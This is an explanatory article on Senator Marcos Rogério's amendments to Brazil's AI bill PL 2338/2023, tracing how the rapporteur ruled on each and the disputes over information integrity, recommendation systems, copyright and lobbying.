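# Marcos Rogério's amendments to Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

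## The bill, the committee and how amendments were decided

In 2024 Senator Marcos Rogério filed 17 amendments to PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main artificial intelligence bill, in the temporary Senate committee examining it. The rapporteur, the senator who writes the committee's report and rules on each amendment, accepted three, partly accepted seven and rejected seven.

(PL in the bill's name stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill". After a senator's name it stands for Partido Liberal, a party.)

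Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill on 3 May 2023. Much of it came from a draft by a commission of jurists that he had convened the year before. In August 2023 the Senate created a committee, the CTIA, to examine the jurists' work together with the other AI bills then in the Senate. The committee had up to 120 days, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), but it took almost sixteen months.

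### The two senators

Marcos Rogério belongs to the PL, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and was elected senator for Rondônia, in the western Amazon, for a term from 2019 to 2027. He sat in opposition to the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, though another PL senator, Rogerio Marinho, was opposition leader going into 2025, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Saiba quem serão os líderes partidários no Senado em 2025* (2025). In July 2024, besides his amendments to the AI bill, he filed two requests to postpone the debate and the vote. He has since been elected governor of Rondônia with 57.02% of valid votes in the first round, according to Sória (2026) in *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia no 1º turno*. Larrubia (2026), in *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia*, calls him a "Bolsonarista".

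The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes of Tocantins, is also in the PL, and Senado Federal's annual report for 2024 gives him the same term dates as Rogério. So party alone does not explain why an amendment failed. Gomes was trying to assemble a majority well beyond his own party. When he presented his preliminary text in April 2024, he said he was aiming for a text of minimum consensus. Lula's minister for relations with Congress, Alexandre Padilha, attended, and Orlando Silva, a deputy from the Communist Party of Brazil, praised Gomes's resourcefulness there.

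### What the bill required in mid-2024

The first full rewrite of the bill, or substitute text, shows the design most clearly. Gomes (2024) presented it to the committee on 7 June in *Parecer nº , de 2024*, and Marcos Rogério filed his first seven amendments eleven days later.

The text regulates AI according to the risk of each use. Before a system goes on the market or into service, its developer and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) must carry out a preliminary self-assessment of its level of risk and keep the record for five years. The authorities can reclassify the system after hearing the company's side. Sector regulators can simplify or waive the assessment. Purely private, non-economic use mostly falls outside the law, as do research that stays off the market and systems built only for national defence.

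Some uses are banned outright. The list covers:

- subliminal techniques that push people towards harm, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same effect;
- social scoring by the state, where it is illegitimate or disproportionate;
- systems that make it easier to produce or spread child sexual abuse material;
- predicting crime or reoffending from personality traits or past behaviour;
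- autonomous weapons;
- real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places.

The last ban has wide exceptions. Police could still use live facial recognition in a criminal inquiry with a judge's prior authorisation, to look for victims and missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out warrants.

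Besides the banned uses, the bill lists thirteen high-risk uses, which remain legal but bring extra duties. They include safety controls in critical infrastructure, school admissions, hiring and managing workers, access to essential services, border control, and helping judges establish facts and apply the law. Self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis are included only where people face a relevant risk. The thirteenth item covers the large-scale, largely automated recommendation and distribution of content by online services that aim to maximise the time people spend on them, which in practice means social network feeds.

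A company with a high-risk system must appoint a governance officer, document how the system works, log its operation automatically, test its reliability, and use representative training data. It must also prevent discriminatory bias through its data management and encourage diversity in its development teams. The text qualifies these duties with the words "reasonable efforts" and allows sector regulators to relax them.

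The most demanding duty is the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of a system's risks to fundamental rights and the measures that reduce them. Its four stages are preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. The assessors must record the system's benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, and the number of people it might affect. Where harm could be irreversible, they must also consider incomplete or speculative evidence. Affected groups should take part where possible, given the risk and the size of the organisation. The company then publishes the conclusions, except for trade secrets, and repeats the assessment throughout the system's life.

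People affected by any AI system get the right to know they are dealing with one, and rights to privacy, human participation in decisions and freedom from unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk or produces significant legal effects, they can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. The company can substitute another effective form of review if it proves that human review is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

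Enforcement falls to the SIA, a national system of AI regulation and governance. Gomes proposed that existing sector regulators keep their powers over AI in their own fields, while a coordinating authority designated by the federal government issues general rules and covers areas with no sector regulator. A council of regulators helps to harmonise their work. The SIA can also add new uses to the high-risk list without going back to Congress. The coordinating authority can issue warnings, fine an offender up to R$50 million per infringement or, for a private company, up to 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil, and suspend a system permanently. It can also publicise the offence, forbid the processing of particular databases, and bar a company from supervised test environments (sandboxes) for up to five years.

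The June text uses the term "information integrity" in several provisions. This matters for the amendments because those provisions were open to objection from anyone worried that an AI law would become a law about online speech. Gomes defined the term as a property of information that is, taken together, mostly accurate, consistent and reliable. The text lists it among the law's foundations and makes a risk to it one of the grounds for adding a use to the high-risk list. Developers of general-purpose models would have to test for such risks before release, and companies would have to report serious violations of information integrity as incidents.

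### From filing to the floor

A senator files an amendment with the committee, which numbers it in order of arrival and sends it to the rapporteur. By 3 December 2024 the committee had numbered 198 amendments.

The rapporteur then rules on the amendment in the report or, if the report is already out, in a supplementary opinion (*complementação de voto*). At the end of each document, Gomes listed by number the amendments he accepted and those he partly accepted, and rejected "the rest". An amendment missing from both lists was therefore rejected, whether or not he gave a reason.

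The ruling comes with a new substitute text that includes whatever he has accepted. Rulings can still change at this point. The procedural file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that several changed in the last week. Amendments 15, 16, 49 and 52, all from other senators, were listed as accepted on 28 November but only partly accepted on 3 December. Four amendments by Senator Mecias de Jesus, numbers 142 to 145, went from partly accepted to rejected over the same period.

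On 5 December the committee approved Gomes's report, which became the committee's opinion, and the substitute text became Amendment 199. The bill then went to the Senate floor, where senators could file new amendments and parties could ask for a separate vote on a single amendment. When the floor adopts a substitute, the earlier committee amendments lapse, so the changes Marcos Rogério won in committee could survive only as wording in Amendment 199.

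### What "partly accepted" shows

It shows that the rapporteur credited some element of the amendment in his text, but not how large that element was or whether he used the senator's words.

In the June report, Gomes explained his first three uses of the label, which differ a good deal. Amendment 1, by Senator Astronauta Marcos Pontes, was a complete alternative bill of 22 articles, but Gomes took only its general principles. Senator Carlos Viana made two requests in Amendment 3. Gomes refused to drop credit scoring from the high-risk list but cut back the biometric systems on it. Amendment 5, by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso, would have committed federal money to AI training and research. Gomes instead added a guideline that the state should encourage training, without committing any money.

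The label is also weak evidence that an amendment caused a change. Several senators, and people outside the Senate, might ask for the same change. On the eve of the committee's vote, Congresso em Foco reported that objections from business and the big technology companies had held the bill up since the middle of the year, over fears of excessive regulation and over responsibility for content. Gomes had responded by removing some of the costs to business and simplifying the rules for innovation and experimentation. If a later text gives Marcos Rogério something he asked for, Gomes may have been answering him, the companies, or both. The only reasonable test is to compare the amendment with the versions of the bill before and after it.

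Even the lists are not quite clean. In the final ruling Amendment 183, by Senator Izalci Lucas, is both accepted and partly accepted.

The final lists record 84 different amendments as accepted, wholly or in part, out of the 194 that were not withdrawn (43%). For Marcos Rogério, the figure is ten out of 17 (59%). His rate is somewhat higher than the overall one, but seven of his ten were accepted only in part, and the count does not distinguish between changing a word and deleting an article.

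### The texts in order

The dates and rulings below come from the Senado Federal's procedural file, except the 24 April entry, which comes from that day's meeting minutes. The last column gives the status of Marcos Rogério's amendments on each date.

| Date (2024) | Text | Marcos Rogério's amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 April | Preliminary text, open to suggestions until 8 May | None filed |
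| 7 June | Report with the first substitute text | None filed |
| 18 June | New report with a revised substitute | 73 to 79 arrive the same day and await a ruling |
| 4 July | Supplementary opinion | 75 accepted; the other ten then on file rejected |
| 28 November | Supplementary opinion, in two versions | 74 and 75 accepted; 78 partly accepted |
| 3 December | Supplementary opinion | 74 and 75 accepted; 76, 78, 79, 120, 151, 153 and 158 partly accepted |
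| 5 December | Supplementary opinion, which the committee approves as Amendment 199 | As on 3 December, with 157 now accepted |

The two versions of 28 November differ in their treatment of a few other senators' amendments and agree on all of his.

The committee put off the vote on 9 July. Marcos Rogério had filed his two requests for postponement that day. They were still pending when the committee took the bill up again on 28 November, and the chair declared them moot.

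The bill's article numbers can be misleading. The high-risk list is in article 17 of Pacheco's original bill but article 14 of the June substitute, so the subject of an amendment "to article 17" may depend on which text its author was using. The June substitute also has two of each of articles 32 to 35 and article 39, and its numbering jumps from 46 to 52. Its clause on entry into force refers to the practices banned by articles 13 and 14, although article 14 bans nothing. It is safer to identify a provision by its subject, and to give an article number only with the date of the text.

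## The eleven amendments of June and July 2024

Marcos Rogério filed amendments 73 to 79 on 18 June, the day Gomes read his revised report to the committee. He filed amendments 120 to 123 on 3 July, the day before Gomes ruled on all eleven. Eight concern the bill's first four articles, which set out its scope, foundations, principles and definitions. The other three deal with algorithmic impact assessment and the classification of high-risk systems.

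The Senado Federal procedural file gives the exact provision for each of the first seven amendments. It gives the four July amendments only bare titles, such as "emenda CTIA 2", so the table takes their subjects from Gomes's opinion of 4 July, which sorts the amendments by topic.

| No. | Target | 4 July | 28 November | 3 and 5 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73 | Two definitions (art. 4, items XIV and XVI) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
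| 74 | Deletion of a definition (art. 4, item XXXV) | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 75 | A foundation of the law (art. 2, item XVIII) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 76 | Deletion of a principle (art. 3, item X) | Rejected | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 77 | Two principles (art. 3, items II and VI) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 78 | Two exceptions to the law (art. 1, items a and c) | Rejected | Partly accepted | Partly accepted |
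| 79 | Opening words of art. 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 120 | Algorithmic impact assessment | Rejected | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 121 | High-risk classification | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 122 | High-risk classification | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 123 | Preliminary provisions (arts. 1 to 4) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

### Trade secrets and the governance officer

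Only amendment 75 succeeded at the first attempt. Gomes accepted it together with Senator Laércio Oliveira's amendment 96 and added the protection of trade and industrial secrets to the foundations in article 2 (Senado Federal, *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024).

A foundation imposes no duty and mainly gives a company something to cite when a regulator or judge interprets the rest of the law, for instance to decide how much of an impact assessment the company must publish. The June text already let companies keep trade secrets out of the published conclusions, so the practical gain was probably small.

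Gomes rejected amendments 73, 74, 76 to 79 and 123 as a block, along with similar amendments from other senators. He said articles 1 to 4 had to stay as broad as he had drafted them to protect rights adequately, and gave no separate reason for any of the seven. By 28 November he had changed his mind about 74 and 78.

Amendment 74 deleted the definition of the *encarregado*, the governance officer whom the June text required companies with high-risk systems to appoint. In November, according to Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes said he was removing the concept so as not to make companies' internal governance rigid, and to leave them some discretion over it. (The transcript has him wanting not to "enrich" these structures. *Enriquecer* is almost certainly a slip for *enrijecer*, to stiffen.)

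Amendment 74 has the clearest effect of the eleven. In it, Marcos Rogério asked for a deletion, and Gomes made it, though he also credited amendment 67 by Marcos Pontes and amendments 80 and 99 by Oliveira. The file describes 67 and 74 in almost the same words, and both arrived on 18 June.

The two offices may have received the same suggestion. Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) transcribes that day's meeting, where Oliveira described how someone brings a senator an idea, and the senator likes it and files it as an amendment. At the same meeting, Marcos Rogério said that various industries had been coming to his office with requests about the bill.

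### What the law covers

Amendment 79 would change the opening words of article 1, and amendment 78 would change two of the exceptions that follow.

A day earlier, Izalci Lucas had filed amendment 37, which targeted the same passages. Lucas wanted to limit the whole law to high-risk systems and widen the exceptions. Gomes rejected the amendment on 18 June. The overlap suggests that Marcos Rogério wanted something similar, though his wording may have differed.

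In November, Gomes gave way on the exceptions and partly accepted amendment 78, together with Oliveira's amendment 94. He credited both with improving two exceptions, one for individuals who use AI for non-economic purposes and one for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. The law still applies to testing in real conditions, so a company could not claim the exception for trying out an unfinished system on the public.

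The text of 7 June already exempted most purely private use and research that was not put on the market. The November text extended these exceptions, and Gomes called this one of its most marked changes.

Attempts to limit the law to high-risk systems failed. In the same November speech, Gomes said the bill concentrated on high-risk technology but kept a minimum set of rights and general obligations that applied at any level of risk. At that point he still counted 79 as rejected.

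### Assessments from June to December

The bill's rules on its two kinds of assessment changed at different times. The text of 7 June required both a preliminary check of a system's level of risk and a full algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems.

In his revised report of 18 June, Gomes accepted amendment 13, by Alessandro Vieira, which made public participation in the impact assessment the rule instead of something to do "whenever possible". But he also exempted distributors from carrying out the assessment, since they neither design a system nor put it to use, which left the duty with developers and deployers.

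On 4 July, Gomes considered amendment 120 together with five others on impact assessment: 63, 65 and 66 by Pontes, and 87 and 88 by Oliveira. His reply covers public participation, publication of the results and the hiring of outside consultants, which were probably the provisions the six amendments opposed. Amendment 66 would have deleted article 28 of the 7 June text, which covered public participation. Gomes rejected all six, arguing that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny and some minimum guarantees to be compatible with protecting rights. He added that publication would in any case have to be weighed against intellectual property and trade secrets.

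The largest change came on 28 November, when Gomes made the preliminary assessment a voluntary good practice rather than a requirement, with incentives for companies that do it. He presented this as a way to encourage active risk management instead of box-ticking. The change reduces paperwork, but it also removes a safeguard, because the assessment required companies to record whether their systems were high-risk. If a company skips it, the high-risk duties still apply, but the company can miss or ignore this, and a regulator has no record to check.

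He also accepted Lucas's amendment 104, which he had rejected in July, and dropped large scale as a criterion for high risk. He said the criterion could have imposed a heavy regulatory burden, since most AI systems train on large amounts of data. With fewer systems classified as high-risk, fewer would also need impact assessments.

Gomes attributed neither change to amendment 120, which he still listed as rejected that day. The December text kept the preliminary assessment voluntary and the impact assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, but with lighter duties. He then credited amendment 120, in part, with the lighter duties.

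### The credits of 3 December

Three of Marcos Rogério's amendments, 76, 79 and 120, went from rejected to partly accepted on 3 December. Gomes called this a correction, saying his earlier opinions had not mentioned that he had taken something from the amendments. If that is right, the concessions were already in the bill, and the new status did not change its text.

The lists mostly support him. Fifteen June and July amendments from seven senators made the same move that day, including all six in the July group on impact assessment except 88. It seems more likely that someone went back over the files than that Gomes made fifteen new deals in five days.

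The substance suggests the same about amendment 79. In December Gomes credited 78 and 79 with changes to the scope and exceptions in article 1, and to the rights of affected people in article 6. The exceptions were in the text by 28 November. On 4 July, explaining why he rejected other senators' amendments on rights, Gomes had said that he had already trimmed the basic rights and tied the heavier obligations to high-risk systems. According to the file, neither 78 nor 79 targets article 6. Pontes's amendment 59 does, and it too became partly accepted on 3 December, so he may deserve more of the credit for the changes to rights.

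Amendment 120 is less certain. The known loosening of the assessment rules came in November, before the credit, which fits Gomes's account. But most of it concerned the preliminary assessment, while Amendment 120 was about the impact assessment. Gomes was still negotiating that week, so a late change to the impact assessment articles is possible.

Amendment 76, the oddest of the three, would have deleted one principle from article 3. A deletion is hard to accept in part, so Gomes presumably reworded the principle instead. When he read out his opinion on 5 December, he also attributed the amendment to Marcos Pontes. The file lists it as Marcos Rogério's, which is almost certainly right, because Marcos Rogério's seven June amendments are titled "Emenda 1" to "Emenda 7" and number 76 is "Emenda 4".

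### The five that failed

Gomes never accepted any part of amendments 73, 77, 121, 122 or 123. The only reason on record for rejecting 73, 77 and 123 is the general one about keeping articles 1 to 4 broad. He gave no reason for rejecting 121 and 122 and only listed them among the amendments on how to classify high-risk systems.

Other senators' amendments, however, did make the classification rules lighter. The best example is number 126, which Vanderlan Cardoso filed on the same day as 121 and 122. In *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, Cardoso argued that legal rules should depend on how a technology is used, not where. A hospital may use a blade as a scalpel, which calls for strict rules, or in scissors for cutting labels, which doesn't. Similarly, an AI system isn't dangerous merely because a school or hospital uses it.

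Cardoso proposed that the high-risk article take account of the likelihood and severity of harm, that the item on critical infrastructure be narrowed, and that a system be left off the high-risk list if it does not determine a decision on its own. On 4 July, Gomes added the first proposal to the article in nearly Cardoso's words and narrowed the infrastructure item, also crediting amendments by Lucas and Carlos Portinho. He did not mention the third proposal.

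The rejection of amendments 121 and 122 is weak evidence of the bill's direction. Gomes made concessions on high-risk classification that day and again in November, though none was attributed to Marcos Rogério.

### The case for more time

Marcos Rogério wanted to slow the bill down as well as amend it. On 18 June he told the committee that this would not be an ordinary bill in any parliament, and that Europe had regulated early and already had to make reforms. The EU's AI Act only entered into force that August, so he may have meant changes to the draft. He praised Gomes as a rapporteur who had not fallen in love with his own report, and promised to study the subject in depth.

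Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, was less patient. He wanted a vote before the July recess and complained that people who had already taken part in the hearings and submitted 40 amendments were now bringing 40 or 50 more. Gomes also suspected delay for its own sake. Addressing Marcos Rogério by name, he recalled a campaign by gas-lighting suppliers against electricity that used a cartoon of some twenty people flying off an electrified pole. Still, the committee approved Pontes's request for five more hearings, and the vote was postponed to 9 July.

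On 18 June, Vieira suggested that senators could bring their amendments back in later committees, but Viana answered that under the Senate's rules the bill would go straight to the floor, which was a good reason to want the time in committee.

On 9 July Marcos Rogério opened with a point of order, which Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records in full. He said that Viana had granted a collective review, a period of up to five days for senators to study a report before voting, at the end of the 4 July meeting, when only six members had registered as present. He argued that granting a review is part of the committee's decision-making and so requires a majority of members in attendance. The review was therefore void, he said, and the committee would have to grant it again at a meeting with a quorum, which would have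 delayed the vote.

Viana rejected the point, saying that he had granted the review at the 18th meeting and had only made a comment on 4 July. The records contradict him and support Marcos Rogério's account of what happened, whether or not Marcos Rogério read the rules correctly. The earlier review dates from the 16th meeting, on 18 June, and in the transcript of 4 July Viana says that the collective review "is granted".

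It made no difference, because Viana then announced that there would be no vote that day. He and Gomes had agreed that morning that the disputed points needed clearing up first. Marcos Rogério thanked him and made his case anyway. He said he had gone through the text article by article and that AI was the smaller part of it, while much of the rest dealt with online networks and disinformation. He was exaggerating, since most of the June text sets out duties for those who develop and deploy AI, but it did contain the provisions he had in mind. He wanted Brazil to take free, democratic countries as its model, and said he wanted the bill to advance once senators were comfortable with the text.

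On the same day, he filed two requests for postponement until 14 August: request 10 for the debate and request 11 for the vote. The committee never voted on either request. When it next took up the text, on 28 November, Viana declared both moot because 14 August had passed.

Marcos Rogério had asked for five weeks and got more than four months. His requests probably had little to do with it, because Viana had called off the July vote before taking them up, business was pressing for changes, and Viana was then on leave for most of the period. But the extra time did matter for his amendments. On 9 July he had one acceptance and ten rejections, and a vote that day would have kept that result.

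## The six amendments of December 2024

On 28 November Viana gave senators until Monday, 2 December, to file more amendments, and planned the vote for the next day. The committee received 47 that Monday, six of them from Marcos Rogério. Gomes accepted one of the six (157), accepted three in part (151, 153 and 158) and rejected two (152 and 154).

The table compares the texts of 28 November and 5 December on the main points. It draws on Gomes's speeches to the committee and on the wording that Brasil de Fato published on the day of the vote.

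| Provision | 28 November | 5 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk list | Includes automated recommendation and distribution of content by online services | Item deleted |
| Grounds for adding high-risk uses (art. 15) | Include risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism | Ground deleted |
| Duties before release (art. 31) | Developers must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, free expression and access to information | Article deleted |
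| Information integrity as a foundation of the law | Present | Present |
| Serious incidents that companies must report (art. 42) | Include serious violations of fundamental rights | No change |
| Regulation of online content | No article | New art. 77 |
| Review of the law | No clause | New art. 78 |

### Amendment 153 and the high-risk list

The first three changes in the table come at least partly from amendment 153. The Senado Federal's file lists the amendment's subject as the risk of internet censorship.

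Gomes first credited it with taking "internet application" systems off the high-risk list. In Brazilian law, an internet application is an online service, but this item concerned social network feeds. Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024) describes these systems as essentially the algorithms of YouTube, Google, X, TikTok and Meta. Without the item, the platforms would not have to carry out an impact assessment or meet the other high-risk duties for their feeds.

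According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the 5 December meeting, Gomes called the item excessively generic and said its imprecision could harm important sectors, including ones tied to free expression. That is as much a reason to redraft the item as to delete it, but he rejected two amendments that would have kept or altered it, 177 by Mecias de Jesus and 179 by Humberto Costa.

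Marcos Rogério shares the credit for the deletion. Gomes also named amendment 183, by Izalci Lucas, and amendment 165, by Mecias de Jesus, who had also filed amendment 177.

The second change removed one of the grounds on which the SIA can add uses to the list. The text of 28 November still let it do so because of a risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Gomes defended this approach when he read that text to the committee, saying that classification would now take account of rights such as free expression, and that information integrity was inseparable from it (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 28 November 2024). When he removed the ground a week later, he said the bill could never be used to affect free expression.

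The deleted ground included risk to free expression, so an amendment against censorship removed a reason for regulators to act on systems that suppress speech. This makes sense only if you worry more about the regulator than about the platform.

Gomes deleted article 31, which he described as dealing with generative AI, for the same reasons. He cut more than the dispute required, because the article also obliged developers to look for risks to fundamental rights and the environment before putting a system on the market. He kept article 30, which set separate duties for general-purpose and generative models that pose a systemic risk.

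### Amendment 157 and "specific legislation"

After amendment 153, regulators could still have tried to return recommendation systems to the high-risk list on other grounds. Amendment 157 addressed that possibility. In *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, Rogério (2024) proposed an article that would let only specific legislation regulate aspects of online content circulation that may affect free expression, expressly including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content.

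His argument rests on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that Brazil has made part of its own law. The article's third paragraph allows restrictions on free expression only if they pass a three-part test:

1. Legality: a clear and express legal rule must set out the restriction beforehand.
2. Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect fundamental rights, national security, public order, health or morals.
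3. Necessity and proportionality: it must go no further than its aim requires.

Marcos Rogério relies on the first part. He argues that if a restriction needs a statute, an agency cannot impose it by regulation alone, so regulators should not decide by themselves how platforms may use AI to moderate or recommend content.

This is a decent argument against giving the SIA an open-ended power, but it doesn't support the word "specific". The AI bill would also be a statute, so clear rules on recommendation systems in it would meet the legality requirement just as well as rules in a separate law. Some of the duties the amendment could block also probably don't restrict expression, since making a platform document how its feed works, for example, doesn't stop anyone from posting.

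One ordinary law cannot prevent Congress from passing another, so the article would mainly bind regulators and guide judges. In the short run it also meant no new rules, because Congress had shelved the obvious candidate for specific legislation, a proposal to regulate platforms known as the "Fake News Bill", earlier in 2024 (Martins, 2025, *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*). Meanwhile, the Supreme Court was considering the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's general internet law. Marcos Rogério brought this up on 5 December and said that only the people's elected representatives could legitimately regulate the matter.

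Amendment 157 was in neither of Gomes's lists on 3 December, so it stood rejected. The committee was due to vote that day, but government and opposition senators objected to two points in the report. Congresso em Foco reported that Gomes gave the two sides 48 hours to respond and that Viana promised a vote that Thursday with or without agreement.

Amendment 157 was on the accepted list of 5 December. It is the only amendment from any senator whose status differs between that list and the one of 3 December. Brasil de Fato reported that a deal between the government and the opposition had made it possible to approve the bill without a recorded vote. Accepting 157 was probably part of that deal.

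The amendment became article 77. Gomes told the committee that the article was there to prevent interpretations that restrict free expression. That makes it sound like a guide to reading the law, but the amendment takes a whole subject away from regulators. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said that pressure from technology companies and far-right parties had put moderation and recommendation systems outside the law and left them to possible future legislation. Gomes's decision to accept the amendment in full fits better with this account than with his explanation to the committee.

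### The "ministry of truth"

Marcos Rogério explained his objection to information integrity shortly before the vote on 5 December. He said the idea left room for every kind of interpretation and control, and asked who would have the power to decide what is reliable, accurate or consistent. He said the government had recently given one of its bodies the job of judging what is information and what is disinformation, making it a kind of "ministry of truth". He had worked to keep the bill from creating or confirming such a body. He then announced that the text on information integrity had been removed.

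It wasn't. The words he had just read out, about protecting and promoting the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information, come from the foundations of the law, and Brasil de Fato quotes them as a passage Gomes kept. Gomes had removed the provisions that put this idea into practice.

Amendment 154 would have deleted a phrase on serious violations of fundamental rights from the rule defining which incidents companies must report. Gomes said its subject was similar to that of Amendment 153, but he kept the phrase because it concerned the reporting of serious incidents. The June version of this rule also named information integrity, so that concept probably kept one practical use in the bill. Treating the two amendments differently was reasonable, because a regulator who receives a report after something has gone wrong has less influence over content than one who decides in advance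 which systems are dangerous.

Humberto Costa, of President Lula's Workers' Party (PT), had answered the "ministry of truth" argument before Marcos Rogério made it. He called the disagreement artificial, because the bill dealt neither with fake news nor with who spreads it. He argued that if someone asks an AI system for an article and gets one full of false information, whoever made the system is responsible, and that a paying customer should be able to count on something accurate. This is close to a consumer protection argument. It supports article 31 well, but it is weaker for the item on recommendation systems, because they select what people see and don't write it.

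Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, defended the principle as a way to fight deepfakes, which he said people use to manipulate others and spread lies. Viana closed the debate by saying, on behalf of all the committee's senators, that only those who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. Neither remark helps Costa's case, because both connect the principle with the spread of falsehoods, which he had just said was not the issue.

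Rodrigues said he wanted the floor to debate amendments 153 and 157 again, but he played down the loss, telling reporters that Gomes had removed a rather confusing provision and that the principle was unharmed. André Fernandes, the director of a law and technology institute in Recife, called the change a dilution of the bill that might have no effect, since information integrity was still one of the bill's foundations. This seems too relaxed, because article 31 required developers to act, whereas a foundation helps judges interpret the law.

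Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders made the best reply to the censorship charge. She told the Pulitzer Center article's reporters that information integrity is about making the systems more reliable and should not be a tool for making platforms moderate individual pieces of content. The bill supports her in that high-risk status brought assessments and documentation, not orders to take down posts. Still, someone has to judge whether a feed threatens the accuracy of information, and Rafael Zanatta, a director of the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, said in the same article that specialists had no uniform understanding of information integrity.

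The government later defended the concept of information integrity. Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, points out in the presentation *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação* that the UN, the G20 and the OECD have adopted the concept, and argues that strengthening it protects free expression. This answers the charge that Brazil invented the idea, but not Marcos Rogério's question about who would apply it. His objection was strongest against the ground in article 15, which left that judgement to regulators. It was much weaker against the foundation, and it gave no reason to drop developers' duties on the environment.

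### Copyright, labour and review

Amendment 151, on copyright, was "partly accepted", but Gomes did not say what he had taken from it. He grouped it with six other amendments and said he had adjusted the copyright articles to balance the interests of the sectors affected. Marcos Rogério told the committee that he had not insisted on his amendment, out of respect for the rapporteur's position.

Rogério said he agreed with the aim of protecting creators and objected only to putting the copyright rules in the AI bill. Copyright has its own statute, and new rules in an AI law could conflict with it. Judges would then have to decide which law prevails based on which is newer and which is more specific. He proposed a separate, urgent bill to amend the copyright statute, which Congress could pass while the Chamber of Deputies was considering the AI bill.

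The two laws could conflict, but this is probably manageable because the AI law would be newer and, on the training of AI systems, arguably more specific. Under the proposal, artists would have given up provisions already in a bill that was about to pass, in return for a promise. Rodrigues read out the names of artists who had signed a letter supporting Gomes's text, including Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Costa compared creative work to the iron that a metal industry needs, and said that AI companies should pay for their raw material. The provisions stayed in the bill, including one that, according to Martins's summary, requires companies to compensate copyright holders whose content they use for training.

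Gomes rejected amendment 152, which dealt with unions and collective agreements. He also rejected two PT senators' amendments on human supervision, number 180 by Costa and number 188 by Rogério Carvalho. He rejected all three on the grounds that the bill contained minimum guarantees that only guide public policy, and that the executive should develop the subject further. Marcos Rogério probably wanted fewer labour provisions than the bill contained, while the PT senators probably wanted more. Labour protections were already thin. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the November text despite what it called setbacks for workers' fundamental rights.

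According to the file, amendment 158 provides for a three-year review. Gomes accepted it in part by adding article 78, under which the SIA will carry out periodic studies and give opinions on whether the law needs updating. He also credited the article to Nelsinho Trad's amendment 149, on interactive AI. As he described it, the article sets no three-year deadline and provides only for advice, which Congress can ignore.

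### Lobbying

Amendments 153 and 157 suited the large platforms, which may have written them. *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024), by the Brazilian news outlet Nucleo, quotes anonymous sources who took part in or witnessed the bill's revision. They said that technology companies and their allies had fought the restrictions on high-risk systems, and described Marcos Rogério as a spokesperson for big tech on the committee. In the Pulitzer Center article, which Nucleo also reported, people working in or around the Senate call it "common knowledge" that technology companies draft amendments for senators.

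Neither article names a company that drafted any of the six amendments, and neither includes a draft or a record of a meeting. The reporters asked for the lists of visitors to the Senate from 3 to 5 December, but the Senate's security department refused, saying that visitors' names are personal information under the data protection law. The Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests.

Martins offers firmer evidence, but it points to other senators. She reports that a Brazilian delegation met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington in March 2024, and that two senators on the trip later submitted dozens of amendments, some identically worded. She doesn't name the senators. On 5 December, Senator Chico Rodrigues listed the colleagues who had joined him on what seems to be the same trip, and did not include Marcos Rogério.

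Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) identifies 75 government-relations staff at 15 technology companies in Brazil. In it, Zanatta says lobbyists draft texts for lawmakers' aides to present. That makes the allegation plausible in general, but the investigation is mostly about the Fake News Bill.

Companies lobbied on the AI bill, and Marcos Rogério's amendments gave the platforms much of what they wanted. There is no proof that companies wrote any of his text. He had been complaining since July that the bill strayed into online speech, so he also had his own political reasons for the amendments.

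### The child-protection claim

Nucleo's article of 5 December reports that Gomes rejected amendment 157. The Senate's documents show that this was correct for the opinion of 3 December, but that he accepted the amendment on the day the article came out.

The safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material became weaker, and the article also suggests that amendment 157 may have influenced this. The June text banned systems that make such material easier to produce or spread. Gomes's December summary describes a ban on systems that have this as their purpose, which would not cover a general image generator that people misuse. On 28 November Gomes had said that systems capable of facilitating abuse would count as high-risk whatever the company's intention. He had also partly accepted Alessandro Vieira's amendment 133 to strengthen the protection of children, but in December he rejected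 it because the list of banned systems in article 13 already covered abuse material.

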